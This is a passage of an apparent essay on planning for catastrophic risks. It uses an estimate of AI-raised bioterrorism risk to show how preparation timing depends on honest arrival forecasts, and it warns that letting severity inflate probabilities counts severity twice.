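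The numbers strongly support this objection. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that AI might raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. Even at 1.0%, 99 years out of 100 would pass without one. But the increase would mean 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion, which implies an average of roughly 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Six specialists and five superforecasters who reviewed the estimate reached similar medians, although all the forecasts were highly uncertain. No AI hacking incident known so far has caused losses close to that expected yearly loss.

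The objection is right about how much to spend, but a planner also has to decide when to start, and that depends on timing:

latest safe start = expected arrival − time needed to prepare

Suppose a severe hazard will arrive in five years and its defences take four years to build, while a milder one will arrive in two years and its defences take six months. Preparation must start within one year for the severe hazard and within a year and a half for the milder one, so the planner should begin with the severe hazard even though it arrives second. She can work that out only if the arrival dates are honest estimates. If they are very uncertain, she should start on the severe hazard even earlier, because being late would do more harm.

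This calculation goes wrong if forecasters let severity influence their dates or probabilities. If the true chance of a disaster is 1% a year and it would kill a million people, the expected loss is 10,000 lives a year. If a forecaster says 3% because the outcome is so frightening, a planner who multiplies that by the number of deaths will get 30,000, because severity has been counted twice.
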